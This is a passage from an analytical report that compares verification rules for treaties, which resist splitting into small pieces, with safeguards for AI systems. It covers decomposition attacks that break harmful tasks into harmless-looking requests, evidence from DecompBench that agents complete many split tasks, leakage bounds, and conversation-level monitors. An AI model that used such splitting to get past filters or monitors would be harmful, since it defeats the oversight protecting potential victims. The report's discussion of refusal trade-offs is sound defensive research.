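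The annex does not limit the number of small laboratories, and inspectors have no figures for them. More than 10,000 would be needed to produce a tonne, so they could hardly exceed the national ceiling by themselves. But a state that had already acquired 995 kg elsewhere could exceed it with just over fifty small laboratories. An exemption for small sites is therefore safest when the exempt amount per site, multiplied by any plausible number of sites, stays well below the ceiling.

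A treaty can also treat small amounts leniently by allowing later notice while still requiring a report. The sending and receiving governments must normally announce a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical 30 days ahead. For 5 mg or less of saxitoxin, a toxin with diagnostic uses, they may wait until the time of the transfer.

Nuclear safeguards also have a lighter procedure for whole states. In a booklet with figures from 2002, the IAEA counted more than 120 states with little or no nuclear material. Such a state could sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed rules, and the IAEA then generally carried out no inspections there. The IAEA tightened the terms in 2005. No limit applies to the combined holdings of several states. If 120 states each held just under 1 kg of plutonium, the total would be nearly 120 kg, or about fifteen significant quantities. To pool it,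 they would have to move it across borders, and even states with these protocols must report nuclear exports and imports.

### Iraq and the trouble with declared sites

A ceiling works only if somebody reports the parts that count towards it. Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014), inspectors discovered the programme essentially only because the 1991 Gulf War gave them access to its facilities. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors already visited. Their routine access covered only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, so they had no right to see undeclared work even if it was a short walk away.

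Better statistics for material balances would not have helped, because an accurate balance for one building contains no information about another. INFCIRC/153 did allow the IAEA to make a special inspection, at additional locations if necessary, when it considered a state's information inadequate. But inspectors need some reason to consider the information inadequate, and accounts that balance do not give them one.

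In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can choose to accept. According to the IAEA, a state with a protocol must declare all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of activities from uranium mining to waste. It must also let inspectors go anywhere on a nuclear site and visit other places that might hold nuclear material. The governing bodies asked that this access be neither mechanistic nor systematic, so inspectors can use it to pursue particular questions instead of visiting every site in turn.

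The protocols also contain rules aimed directly at splitting. For example, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states requires the states to report each location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. They must also report the combined amount at smaller locations if it exceeds 10 tonnes, counting only locations with more than 1 tonne each. States must therefore declare eight stores of 2 tonnes as a combined 16 tonnes, but they need not declare twenty stores of 0.9 tonnes, which hold 18 tonnes in total.

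The limit for exports is again 10 tonnes, but successive shipments to the same state count together if they exceed 10 tonnes in a year. The UK government (2018) accepted a similar clause in its own protocol. An exporter could still send 9 tonnes to each of two states without reporting either shipment. If "year" means a calendar year, it could also send 9 tonnes to one state in December and another 9 in January. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this timing problem for stocks because its limit applies at all times.

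### Evaluating the whole state

Additional access produces information such as environmental samples, trade records and satellite images, which inspectors cannot add up in kilograms. The IAEA therefore evaluates the state as a whole, checking whether its declarations are complete as well as correct and whether everything the agency knows about the state is consistent with them. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, describes the most favourable result as the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA can draw this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, and for 2001 it did so for nine states.

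To organise the evidence, IAEA analysts work out the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one or import what it lacks. The analysts break each route into steps, estimate how long each would take given the state's industry and expertise, and decide which to watch most closely. For example, a state with a working reactor but no means of separating plutonium from used fuel lacks one obvious step, so a laboratory's unexplained interest in separation is more significant there than in a state with no reactor.

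Analysts can use these routes to connect evidence that, unlike nuclear material, can't be added up in kilograms. They can ask, for example, whether a research project, a purchase and an unexplained building all belong to one route. But the result depends on judgement. Two competent analysts may disagree about a pattern of purchases, whereas anyone with the data can recompute a material balance. Some governments, including Russia's, have objected that evaluating states in this way gives the IAEA's staff too much discretion.

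The IAEA still relies on the approach. A quarterly report on Iran called a comprehensive evaluation of all relevant information "essential" to establishing that there were no signs of diversion (IAEA, 2025). Much also depends on a state's consent. Iran, for example, applied its additional protocol voluntarily from December 2003 and stopped in February 2006.

### Purchases split among suppliers

Many of the goods a weapons programme needs, such as pumps, valves and machine tools, are dual-use, meaning that ordinary factories use them too. A programme can order a few items from each of many firms in different countries, so that every seller sees a small and plausible order. Ben could do the same by buying candles in Nora's village and sugar and cups in two others, where nobody has heard of Nora.

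Governments usually control such exports with lists of goods that need a licence. A catch-all control extends the requirement to unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that they may be for a weapons programme. This prevents a buyer from escaping control merely by choosing unlisted goods. But it brings back the problem of establishing what goods are for, which is especially hard for a firm that sees only one small order.

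Some governments share notices of refused exports so that a buyer cannot simply try one country after another. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, a government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the others. They are then supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

The group also uses refusals as evidence about the buyer's country. EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, reproduces an amendment to the guidelines under which suppliers should show restraint in selling sensitive nuclear technology, especially when more than one government has an active refusal notice against organisations in the buyer's country. A few refused orders for ordinary equipment can thus affect a later decision about an enrichment plant.

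Neither remedy works against the most careful buyer, whose orders are all so innocuous that every government approves them, leaving no refusals to share. Governments could share approvals as well, though exporters regard their customer lists as commercial secrets. Governments already do this in one narrow case. Under a version of the guidelines published by the IAEA, suppliers should inform each other before they authorise or deny exceptional sales to states without full safeguards. These sales must be essential to the safety of existing facilities.

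### South Korea and Iran

Once inspectors put the pieces together, somebody has to decide what they mean. In November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors considered two states that had failed to report nuclear work, and began to treat them very differently.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that South Korean scientists produced 200 mg of enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. In a statement to the IAEA's Board, director general Mohamed ElBaradei said that unreported uranium conversion, enrichment and plutonium separation had taken place on "a number of occasions". The enriched uranium alone would have used at most one five-thousandth of the 1 kg exemption limit, but South Korea had not asked for an exemption or told the IAEA about the work.

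The Board agreed with ElBaradei that the failure to report was "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign that the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's corrective action (chairman's conclusion, IAEA 2004). The Japan Times' *Slap on the wrist for nuclear tests* called the criticism relatively mild and noted that South Korea had avoided referral to the UN Security Council.

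*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* attributes a "confidence deficit" to Iran's "past pattern of concealment". ElBaradei expected the IAEA to need longer than usual to conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows these treaties, the Board found in September 2005 that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance. The matter went to the Security Council the next year. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) lists six states that the IAEA had reported for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

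In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argues that the Board treated Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently, and that its decisions would set unfortunate precedents if left uncorrected. If only the number of unreported activities mattered, South Korea's breaches would also have been hard to excuse, since they went back to the 1980s.

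The Board had reasons to consider more than the number. South Korea disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated, whereas a dissident group revealed Iran's enrichment work, as Ifft notes. Leniency towards states that confess gives others a reason to confess. Yet South Korea disclosed the experiments only after its additional protocol had taken effect, when inspectors were more likely to find them anyway. It had also had a weapons programme in the 1970s. A government comparing the two decisions might reasonably conclude that it would face little punishment for small experiments if it stopped and disclosed them in time.

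### Iklé's question

In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should follow when inspectors detect a violation. He had argued in an earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh what it would gain. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off.

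Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because a violator wins if nobody notices and breaks even otherwise. Let $G$ be the gain from an undetected violation, $p$ the probability of detection and $L$ the loss that a punishment inflicts. Without punishment, the violator can expect to gain $(1-p)G$, which is positive even if $p$ is 95%. If the violator cares only about the expected result, deterrence requires

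$$pL > (1-p)\,G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

If the chance of detection is 95%, a loss of about one-nineteenth of the gain is enough. In the earlier example, the chance of detecting a missing significant quantity at the large plant was 6%, and at that level the loss has to be nearly sixteen times the gain.

These figures assume that governments punish every violation inspectors detect. If they punish only one detected violation in ten, and the violator otherwise keeps the gain, a 95% chance of detection means only a 9.5% chance of punishment, and the required loss rises to 9.5 times the gain. Better inspection cannot make up for this, because even perfect detection would raise the chance of punishment to only 10%.

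Iklé expected governments to hesitate to respond to violations. The injured party might value its longer-term policies more than countering a past evasion, and world opinion was powerless partly because "memory is so short". Small violations make both problems worse, since each one justifies little response and people forget the earlier ones before the later ones happen. Ifft, writing half a century later, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

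### Militarily significant violations

Governments cannot punish every late form or misplaced truck. According to Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019), Washington and Moscow have therefore designed verification since the 1970s to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force of banned missiles without the United States seeing some sign of it.

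Whether this standard resists salami slicing depends on whether officials apply it to each violation alone or to all of them together. Asking only whether the latest violation is significant would let through the incremental violations that worried the Heritage Foundation. Some American critics accused the Soviet Union of choosing violations ambiguous enough for Washington to explain away.

In *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book, Krass is unconvinced by a scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking sheds. Each missile would be 25 to 30 metres long, and many people would have to keep the secret for years. He proposes as a working hypothesis that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to hide. This is plausible for missiles but less reassuring for plutonium, since 8 kg of the metal takes up less than half a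 litre.

Another criticism is that militarily insignificant violations can still matter politically. One extra missile would barely affect the balance between two large arsenals, but it would raise doubts about the owner's intentions. Krass points out that a monitoring system designed only for militarily significant violations would never find that missile, so nobody would know to question those intentions.

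American officials did pursue one violation of doubtful military value. In the early 1980s they discovered that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty limiting missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide defence. Podvig and Woolf say the site was chosen for convenience and the radar was unsuitable for missile defence. The United States still raised the matter formally in 1983, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The case shows that pressure over a minor violation can work, although Washington also wanted to answer critics of its own missile-defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty.

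When a treaty has many members, they find it harder to agree on which violations are significant. Roberts observes that a violation may threaten a few neighbours and hardly anyone else. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

### Five shared design choices

The rules for scattered pieces cover different subjects, but their drafters all had to decide what common total to count the pieces toward, over what period, who is accountable, how to share information and how to respond.

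| Rule | Common total | Period | Accountable party | Information goes to | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted nuclear material | Weighted kilograms, or tonnes | Every moment | The state | The IAEA | The Board decides |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Tonnes | Every moment, and each year | The state | The convention's inspectors | The members' governing bodies decide |
| Small uranium exports | Tonnes sent to one state | A year | The exporting state | The IAEA | The exporter must report them |
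| Refused dual-use exports | Refusals by more than one government | While the notices are active | The buyers' state | Supplier governments | Restraint in sensitive sales |

Holding the state accountable removes much of the advantage of dividing work among laboratories or firms. South Korea said its scientists had acted without senior officials' knowledge, the Arms Control Association reported, but the Board still held the state responsible for the failure to report. This accountability gives a government good reason to watch its own scientists. INFCIRC/153 also requires it to keep a national system of accounts, and Ifft recommends that states outlaw whatever a treaty prohibits and set penalties for violations.

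Sharing information can expose commercial secrets, so INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs and requires it to protect those secrets. A company may let the IAEA see records that it would never show a competitor, which helps explain why a single confidential body so often combines the information.

The same agreement allows the Board to respond without proof of diversion. The Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, once the state has had every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. This standard suits cases where small failures accumulate but none proves anything by itself, though the Board may also choose to do nothing.

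Goldschmidt (2011), in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea for Safeguarding the Foundations*, would reduce that freedom by making sanctions automatic. A penalty known in advance is harder to bargain away, but unlike Schelling's unpredictable reactions, it also shows a cautious violator exactly where to stop. The IAEA's statute already requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, and in South Korea's case the Board avoided that step by expressing serious concern without formally finding non-compliance. Harsher automatic penalties could make its members still more reluctant to make such a finding.

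## Why does judging each message separately fail?

A treaty can require inspectors to add small holdings together, but a message filter can't combine requests because it receives them one at a time. If Ben and a neighbour each order a packet of candles in the same words, a clerk who sees only their orders has to treat them alike. A cleverer clerk would do no better, because nothing in the orders distinguishes Ben from the neighbour.

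### One attacker among 10,000 senders

A message filter has to treat identical messages alike, whoever sends them (the argument from indistinguishability). Suppose 10,000 people send a provider the same request, and one of them is collecting the pieces of a harmful task. Blocking the request stops the attacker but also refuses 9,999 harmless people. Allowing it helps all 10,000, including the attacker. Blocking it at random 1% of the time gives a 1% chance of stopping the attacker and refuses about 100 harmless people. In every case, the attacker's chance of being blocked (recall) equals a harmless user's chance (the false-positive rate), so the filter does no better than picking people at random.

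Small differences between how attackers and honest users word a request help a filter only slightly. Suppose the request comes in two phrasings, and 60% of attackers and 50% of honest users use the first. A filter that blocks the first phrasing has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%. If one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, the filter refuses about 8,300 honest people for every attacker it stops, and attackers who notice can switch to the other phrasing.

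A provider should still block the request if preventing one attack justifies refusing 9,999 honest requests, as it might if the attack could kill many people. An attacker who needs six pieces fails if any indispensable piece is missing, so the provider may be able to withhold only the indispensable piece that the fewest honest people want. The shopkeeper could stop selling birthday candles, which fewer villagers need than flour.

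Ben might then buy his candles elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the idea of combining models that are each safe when tested separately. For example, someone could give the hard but harmless parts of a task to a leading model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker one with poorer safeguards.

Providers regularly face cybersecurity requests that read the same whether the user's purpose is legitimate or malicious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the program or break into it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use information about the user that the message does not contain. OpenAI gives verified users more access. Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity work that has legitimate defensive uses,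 as well as work that is almost always malicious, but its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the blocking for professionals after checking who they are and what they do.

A verified identity does not prove good intentions, and Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Even detailed knowledge of a user may not reveal their intentions. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) describes several cases where Anthropic stopped scientists whose research could have aided biological weapons. The company said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

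### Stated intentions and partial help

The sender's intent is clear from some messages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes training models to give safe answers instead of simply refusing, sorts requests into benign, dual-use and malicious from the wording alone. It acknowledges that intent can be "relatively subjective" and that its classifier labels some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

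*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how models respond to stated intentions. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, with the same subject and level of detail. A model should help fully with the benign version and give only limited help with the other two.

Limited help is a useful third option besides blocking and answering, since the 9,999 honest people get part of what they wanted. It works best when the danger lies in a detail that few of them need. But the test measures whether a model reacts to the intention a user expresses, and an attacker can send the benign version. Ben doesn't have to mention Nora when he buys candles. If a limited answer leaves something out, he can ask for the missing part in another ordinary request.

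### How harmless answers reveal a forbidden one

Judging the answers instead of the requests has a similar problem. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that people can combine permissible outputs into impermissible ones. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure how much such a set of answers reveals.

Suppose Nora wants to find out where a party will be. She gives the school a probability of 49%, the church hall 49%, and Ben's barn, the actual place, 2%. Ben's friends have agreed never to mention the barn. Nora asks one friend whether the party is at the school and another whether it is at the hall, and both truthfully say no. Either answer alone would raise the barn's probability only to about 4%, but the two together raise it to 100%, even though neither friend mentioned the barn.

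Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker gives the forbidden answer before and after the exchange. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. Either friend's answer alone leaks about 0.04 bits, but the two together leak 5.6. The factor in front of the logarithm makes a rise from 10% to 90% count for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold.

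The experiment used 744 multiple-choice questions from a collection used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. At least one safety filter had flagged each question. A small model acted as the attacker and could ask a larger, guarded model up to six simpler questions before answering the original one. On average, this method gave the attacker more information than a standard automated jailbreak did, and it triggered the filters less often.

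The models date from 2024, and specialists had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous. The method also failed in many cases, often because the attacker's smaller questions left out necessary context or merely repeated the forbidden one. Still, the experiment shows that a model can obtain forbidden information without receiving any answer that a filter recognises as forbidden.

The accompanying theory asks what a provider could guarantee. Suppose it alters its answers so that no single one has an expected leakage of more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker asks $k$ questions in separate conversations, so the safeguard cannot take earlier answers into account. The theorem states that

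$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ measures how closely the answers are related to one another, apart from their common connection to the secret. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 bits and $D$ is zero, twenty answers can leak up to 2 bits. That is enough to turn a blind guess among four options into certainty. To keep the same guarantee against 1,000 questions, the provider would have to allow each answer only a fiftieth as much.

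The provider must know which answers are forbidden, what attackers might already believe, and how many questions an attacker can ask. That number is hard to limit if an attacker can keep opening accounts. The theorem alone also doesn't show that leaks accumulate, because it gives only an upper limit, and a second answer may just repeat the first.

The limit itself also has a problem. According to Glukhov and colleagues, $D$ is zero when one true fact fixes every answer, so the separate limits add up. Nora's questions appear to be a counterexample. The location of the party fixes both answers, and each leaks about 0.04 bits, so together they should leak at most about 0.08 bits, but they leak 5.6.

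The problem comes from counting only gains in belief in the forbidden answer. Ruling out the school tells Nora a good deal, but it barely raises her belief in the barn until she has ruled out the hall too. Mutual information, the standard measure, includes what she learns about all three places. By that measure, each answer gives about 1 bit on average and the pair gives about 1.1, so the rule holds. A provider using the narrower measure would have to assume that Nora already had the first friend's answer, and the second would then leak 4.7 bits. Limits on single answers are therefore less reliable than the theorem suggests.

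In a second theorem, Glukhov and colleagues show that a limit on leakage also limits how much an honest user can learn if what that user wants to know largely overlaps with forbidden knowledge. For example, the man delivering the chairs needs the same information that must be kept from Nora. The limit on learning is much looser for people whose questions have little to do with the forbidden subject, so it mainly restricts honest people working close to that subject. The theorem assumes that users want information, so it applies less to somebody who wants a letter edited.

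### A theorem about better classifiers

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), goes further, claiming to prove that no improvement in classifiers that judge single steps can close the gap.

They study systems in which one model, the orchestrator, plans a task and hands the steps to other models. For example, an employee asks for live figures on customer accounts that directors can read on their personal devices. The orchestrator plans three steps: retrieve the records, reformat them, and publish them through an outside service. Each step passes the filters, but together they send personal data outside the company without the agreement that company policy requires. Unlike Ben, the employee makes only one request, and the orchestrator splits it into steps.

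The argument starts from a "fragmentation score". If $f_c(T_i)$ is the score that classifier $c$ gives step $T_i$, then

$$FS = 1 - \max_i \max_c f_c(T_i).$$

The first theorem is that a plan gets past every classifier with threshold $\tau$ exactly when $FS > 1 - \tau$. For instance, if the most suspicious step scores 0.4, $FS$ is 0.6 and the plan gets past a classifier with threshold 0.5. The theorem is true but only restates the definition, since a plan passes when its highest score is below the threshold.

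The second theorem considers a plan that violates policy although its fragmentation score is 1. That score means only that the two classifiers in use flagged none of the steps. Some steps could still be unsafe, and a third classifier might flag them. Classifiers that never flagged anything would give every plan a score of 1. The score therefore doesn't support the proof's conclusions that every step is safe and that no better classifier of steps could help.

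The paper's own results, however, suggest that better classifiers might have caught some of these plans by checking single steps. When Ahad and colleagues asked a language model to look for violations in individual steps, it found at least one in each of the 14 plans. They write that "No entries are pure-SIF", using their abbreviation for the attack, and they locate the gap between recognising surface features and reasoning about meaning. A newer version of one of the two filters also flagged 8 of 87 steps. The paper doesn't report how often the same language model would object to a step in a harmless plan.

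The proposed remedy is to have a model judge the whole plan before any step begins. Combined with fixed rules about data flows, this check detected all ten confirmed attacks. But an attack counted as confirmed only if the same model had judged the plan unsafe, so the check could not have missed one. It raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, but with so few plans, the true false-positive rate could still be about 30%.

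A simpler, sound version of the claim is that any message filter that lets honest people make a request also lets attackers make it. This version needs no fragmentation score, but it does need harmful tasks that people can split into such requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a theoretical study of attackers who secretly pool their answers, limits its definition to tasks whose steps a filter should allow when it sees each one alone. Whether many real tasks meet this condition is an empirical question.

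### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, the fullest test so far of decomposition attacks on agents. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a company's database, file storage and chat system. The benchmark contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

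A valid task had to meet four criteria:

1. The whole task is harmful.
2. It requires several steps that depend on one another.
3. Each step is harmless by itself, and the steps together complete the task.
4. The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safety training.

Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 task templates by hand, each a diagram of steps and the connections between them. They filled in the templates from a catalogue of 335 ordinary operations, such as querying a database or posting a message, and had a language model write the task descriptions. They then used another prompt to split each task into three to nine steps, six on average.

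Seven agents each received every task in two forms, whole and split into steps. The experimenters ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B three times each, and the table below gives their averages. They ran the other four agents once. They cleared the conversation history after each step to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. The agent could therefore build on earlier steps only through the changes those steps had left in the simulated company, such as a saved file. A task counted as completed only if the final result passed every check, and as refused if the agent declined the whole task or any step.

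| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

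Six agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. They refused only 5.5–16.6% of the split tasks and completed 42.7–68.3%. The safety training evidently worked when the harmful goal was in the request but mostly failed when it was not.

Splitting a task also makes it easier, so fewer refusals account for only part of the higher completion rates. When given whole tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter but completed only 15.7%. Its completion rate doubled when it received the steps separately, probably largely because each step was easier than the whole task.

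When an agent did not complete a split task, it had usually tried and failed, for example by sending a database a malformed command or misreading a value saved in an earlier step. Refusals accounted for 2.8–32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 had lower completion rates than smaller models in the same families. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, although both models also refused more often.

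These errors are poor protection because developers are trying to eliminate them for honest customers. If the six agents stopped making them but still refused the same tasks, they would complete between 83% and 94% of the split tasks.

The weak-model control tests whether an attacker needs a capable agent. The experimenters gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks, so it could not replace a capable model on whole tasks. The paper doesn't report how the weak model would have done on the separate steps. It also doesn't test a stronger model without refusals, though an attacker might be able to make one from GLM-5.3, whose weights are public.

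### Synthetic tasks, cleared history and remaining refusals

The DecompBench tasks are invented and set in a simulated company. They are all in English, and nearly half concern audit tampering or financial crime. They were also designed to be easy to split, which favours the attacker. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, which splits up harmful tasks from earlier collections. Refusals fell there too, from 20.3–54.5% to 7.4–24.4%, while completions rose from 29.6–32.6% to 44.7–50.7%. Refusals fell by less than on DecompBench for all three agents. Completions rose by less for two of them, but by more for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

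Attackers have also used this method in at least one real case. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers broke a cyberattack into phases and smaller tasks for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The case does not show how often the method succeeds.

It is harder to know whether honest people would send the same steps. Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 steps, without their context, to three guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. On average the guards labelled about 97% of the steps as benign, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of the labels agreed with most of them. But a harmless request can still be unusual, as thirty identical orders for a single candle would be. To show that the steps were indistinguishable from ordinary users' requests, researchers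 would have to compare the two, and DecompBench does not include that comparison.

Clearing the history removes evidence that a real service may have. A provider that monitors whole conversations or keeps records for each account could notice connections between steps that these agents could not see. The company under attack might also find traces in its own logs. The results therefore measure what happens when each step is reviewed without knowledge of the earlier ones, which is the right test of a message filter but not of everything a provider could do.

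The agents still refused some steps, perhaps partly because the splitting was imperfect. The guard models flagged roughly 3% of steps, or between 41 and 53 on average, depending on the guard. If each flagged step belonged to a different task, a message filter could have caught a step in 16% to 21% of the tasks. Stopping that many attacks would be worthwhile if the filter rarely blocked honest users, but DecompBench has no harmless tasks for measuring false positives. Real attackers could also reword a refused step and try again, whereas the test gave the agents each step in only one form.

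## Can a review of the whole conversation catch what message filters miss?

Monitors that read whole conversations detect more split tasks than monitors that read single messages, just as a clerk who sees Ben's whole basket has more evidence than one who sees a single item. But in tests so far, they have also flagged harmless conversations so often that almost all of their flags on real traffic would be wrong.

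### View, cadence, score and threshold

Pramod and colleagues specify a monitor's view (what it reads), its cadence (how often it judges, such as after every message or only after the AI's messages), and its scoring function, which turns what it reads into a number. In their tests, scores ranged from 1 for harmless to 10 for clearly malicious. The monitor flags the conversation the first time a score reaches the provider's threshold.

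Suppose a monitor scores Ben's basket after each item and gives 1 for the flour, 1.4 once he adds sugar, 3 with the cups, 6.2 with the candles and 8.4 with a paper banner. It flags him at the candles if the threshold is 6, at the banner if it is 8, and not at all if it is 9. A lower threshold produces more flags and produces them earlier.

In the Oxford tests, most monitors wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving a score. A language model may score the same text differently each time, so the experimenters usually averaged five scores.

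Reviewing the whole conversation takes more computation than judging each message alone. In a conversation of 30 messages with 100 words each, a monitor that rereads everything so far after each message processes 46,500 words in total, compared with 3,000 if it reads each message once.

The monitor has to judge what the messages mean together. Scoring each message separately and combining the scores would take less computation, but averaging them does not work, according to an analysis cited in *Cognitive Firewall* (2026). If every request looks harmless, the average does too, however many requests there are. Adding the scores, as inspectors add up MUFs, also fails. An honest plant's errors fall on both sides of zero and partly cancel, but suspicion scores are never negative, so any sufficiently long conversation would exceed the limit.

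*Cognitive Firewall* proposes four separate checks instead of a single score. Before the model answers, a second model checks the user's intent, any claims about who the user is, and the consistency of the conversation. The fourth check covers the answer, and any of the four can block it. A good result on one check therefore can't hide a bad result on another, but the false alarms add up, as they do when a filter checks many messages.

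### The Oxford benchmark

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built at Oxford contains 6,219 transcripts of an AI agent working for a user:

| Type of transcript | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 582 | The user divides a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests, and the agent carries them out |
| Harmless controls | 583 | The user asks for an ordinary task with several steps |
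| Split tasks with distractions | 582 | Harmless requests come between the harmful ones |
| Refusals | 1,644 | A copy of a split task ends with the agent refusing |
| Prompt injections | 2,828 | An email or other outside text contains a malicious instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases |

The requests in the split tasks came from DecomposedHarm, an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of its actions, such as the contents of a web page. No real system or person was involved.

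The experimenters set the ceiling on false positives, which they call a budget, at 10%. With Gemma 4 also serving as the monitor, four of the designs gave these results on split tasks:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's current message | The action in that message | 78.4% |
| The conversation so far | The overall intention of the tasks | 95.6% |
| The conversation so far | The AI's latest action | 94.3% |
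| The user's first message and quotations chosen by another call to a model | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 93.2% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed cases from 21.6% to 4.4%. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor instead, recall (the share of cases caught) rose from 80.7% to 95.9%. Mixing harmless requests into the split tasks helped the attacker only slightly, lowering recall by one to five percentage points.

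Asking the monitor for longer reasoning greatly lengthened its output without consistently improving its results. Pramod and colleagues compared four other monitor prompts with versions that also requested step-by-step reasoning. With Gemma 4, the request made the output at least 49 times longer, and the monitor separated harmful from harmless transcripts slightly better. With Qwen3.6, the output was at least 38 times longer and the separation was slightly worse.

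### Why one message revealed so much

The narrow monitor in the Oxford tests had a recall of 78.4%. That is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads only one message, since guard models found little to flag in the single steps of DecompBench. But those guards read the user's requests, whereas the narrow monitor reads the AI's messages, which can reveal more. A user may write only "send it to the people on the list", but the agent usually announces what it is about to do before acting, and it may fill in details from earlier in the conversation.

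Many of the tasks also include steps that are objectionable in themselves. In one transcript, the agent sends deceptive emails to a company's employees, collects their passwords and logs in as one of them. A reviewer needs little context to object to that. DecompBench was a harder test in this respect because every step had to look harmless.

The AI's messages may have been even more revealing because Pramod and colleagues showed the harmful goal to Gemma 4, which wrote the transcripts. They did this so that it would interpret ambiguous requests as the user meant them, but the agent in the transcripts sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for it. An agent in real use would have to infer the goal.

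To see whether this had made detection easier, the experimenters had Gemma 4 rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal. The full-conversation monitor flagged 40 of the rewritten transcripts, compared with 42 of the originals. But in 34 of those 40, the first message it flagged was a user message, and those were identical in both versions. The check is therefore reassuring about the full-conversation monitor but provides little evidence about the narrow one, whose 78.4% may be too high.

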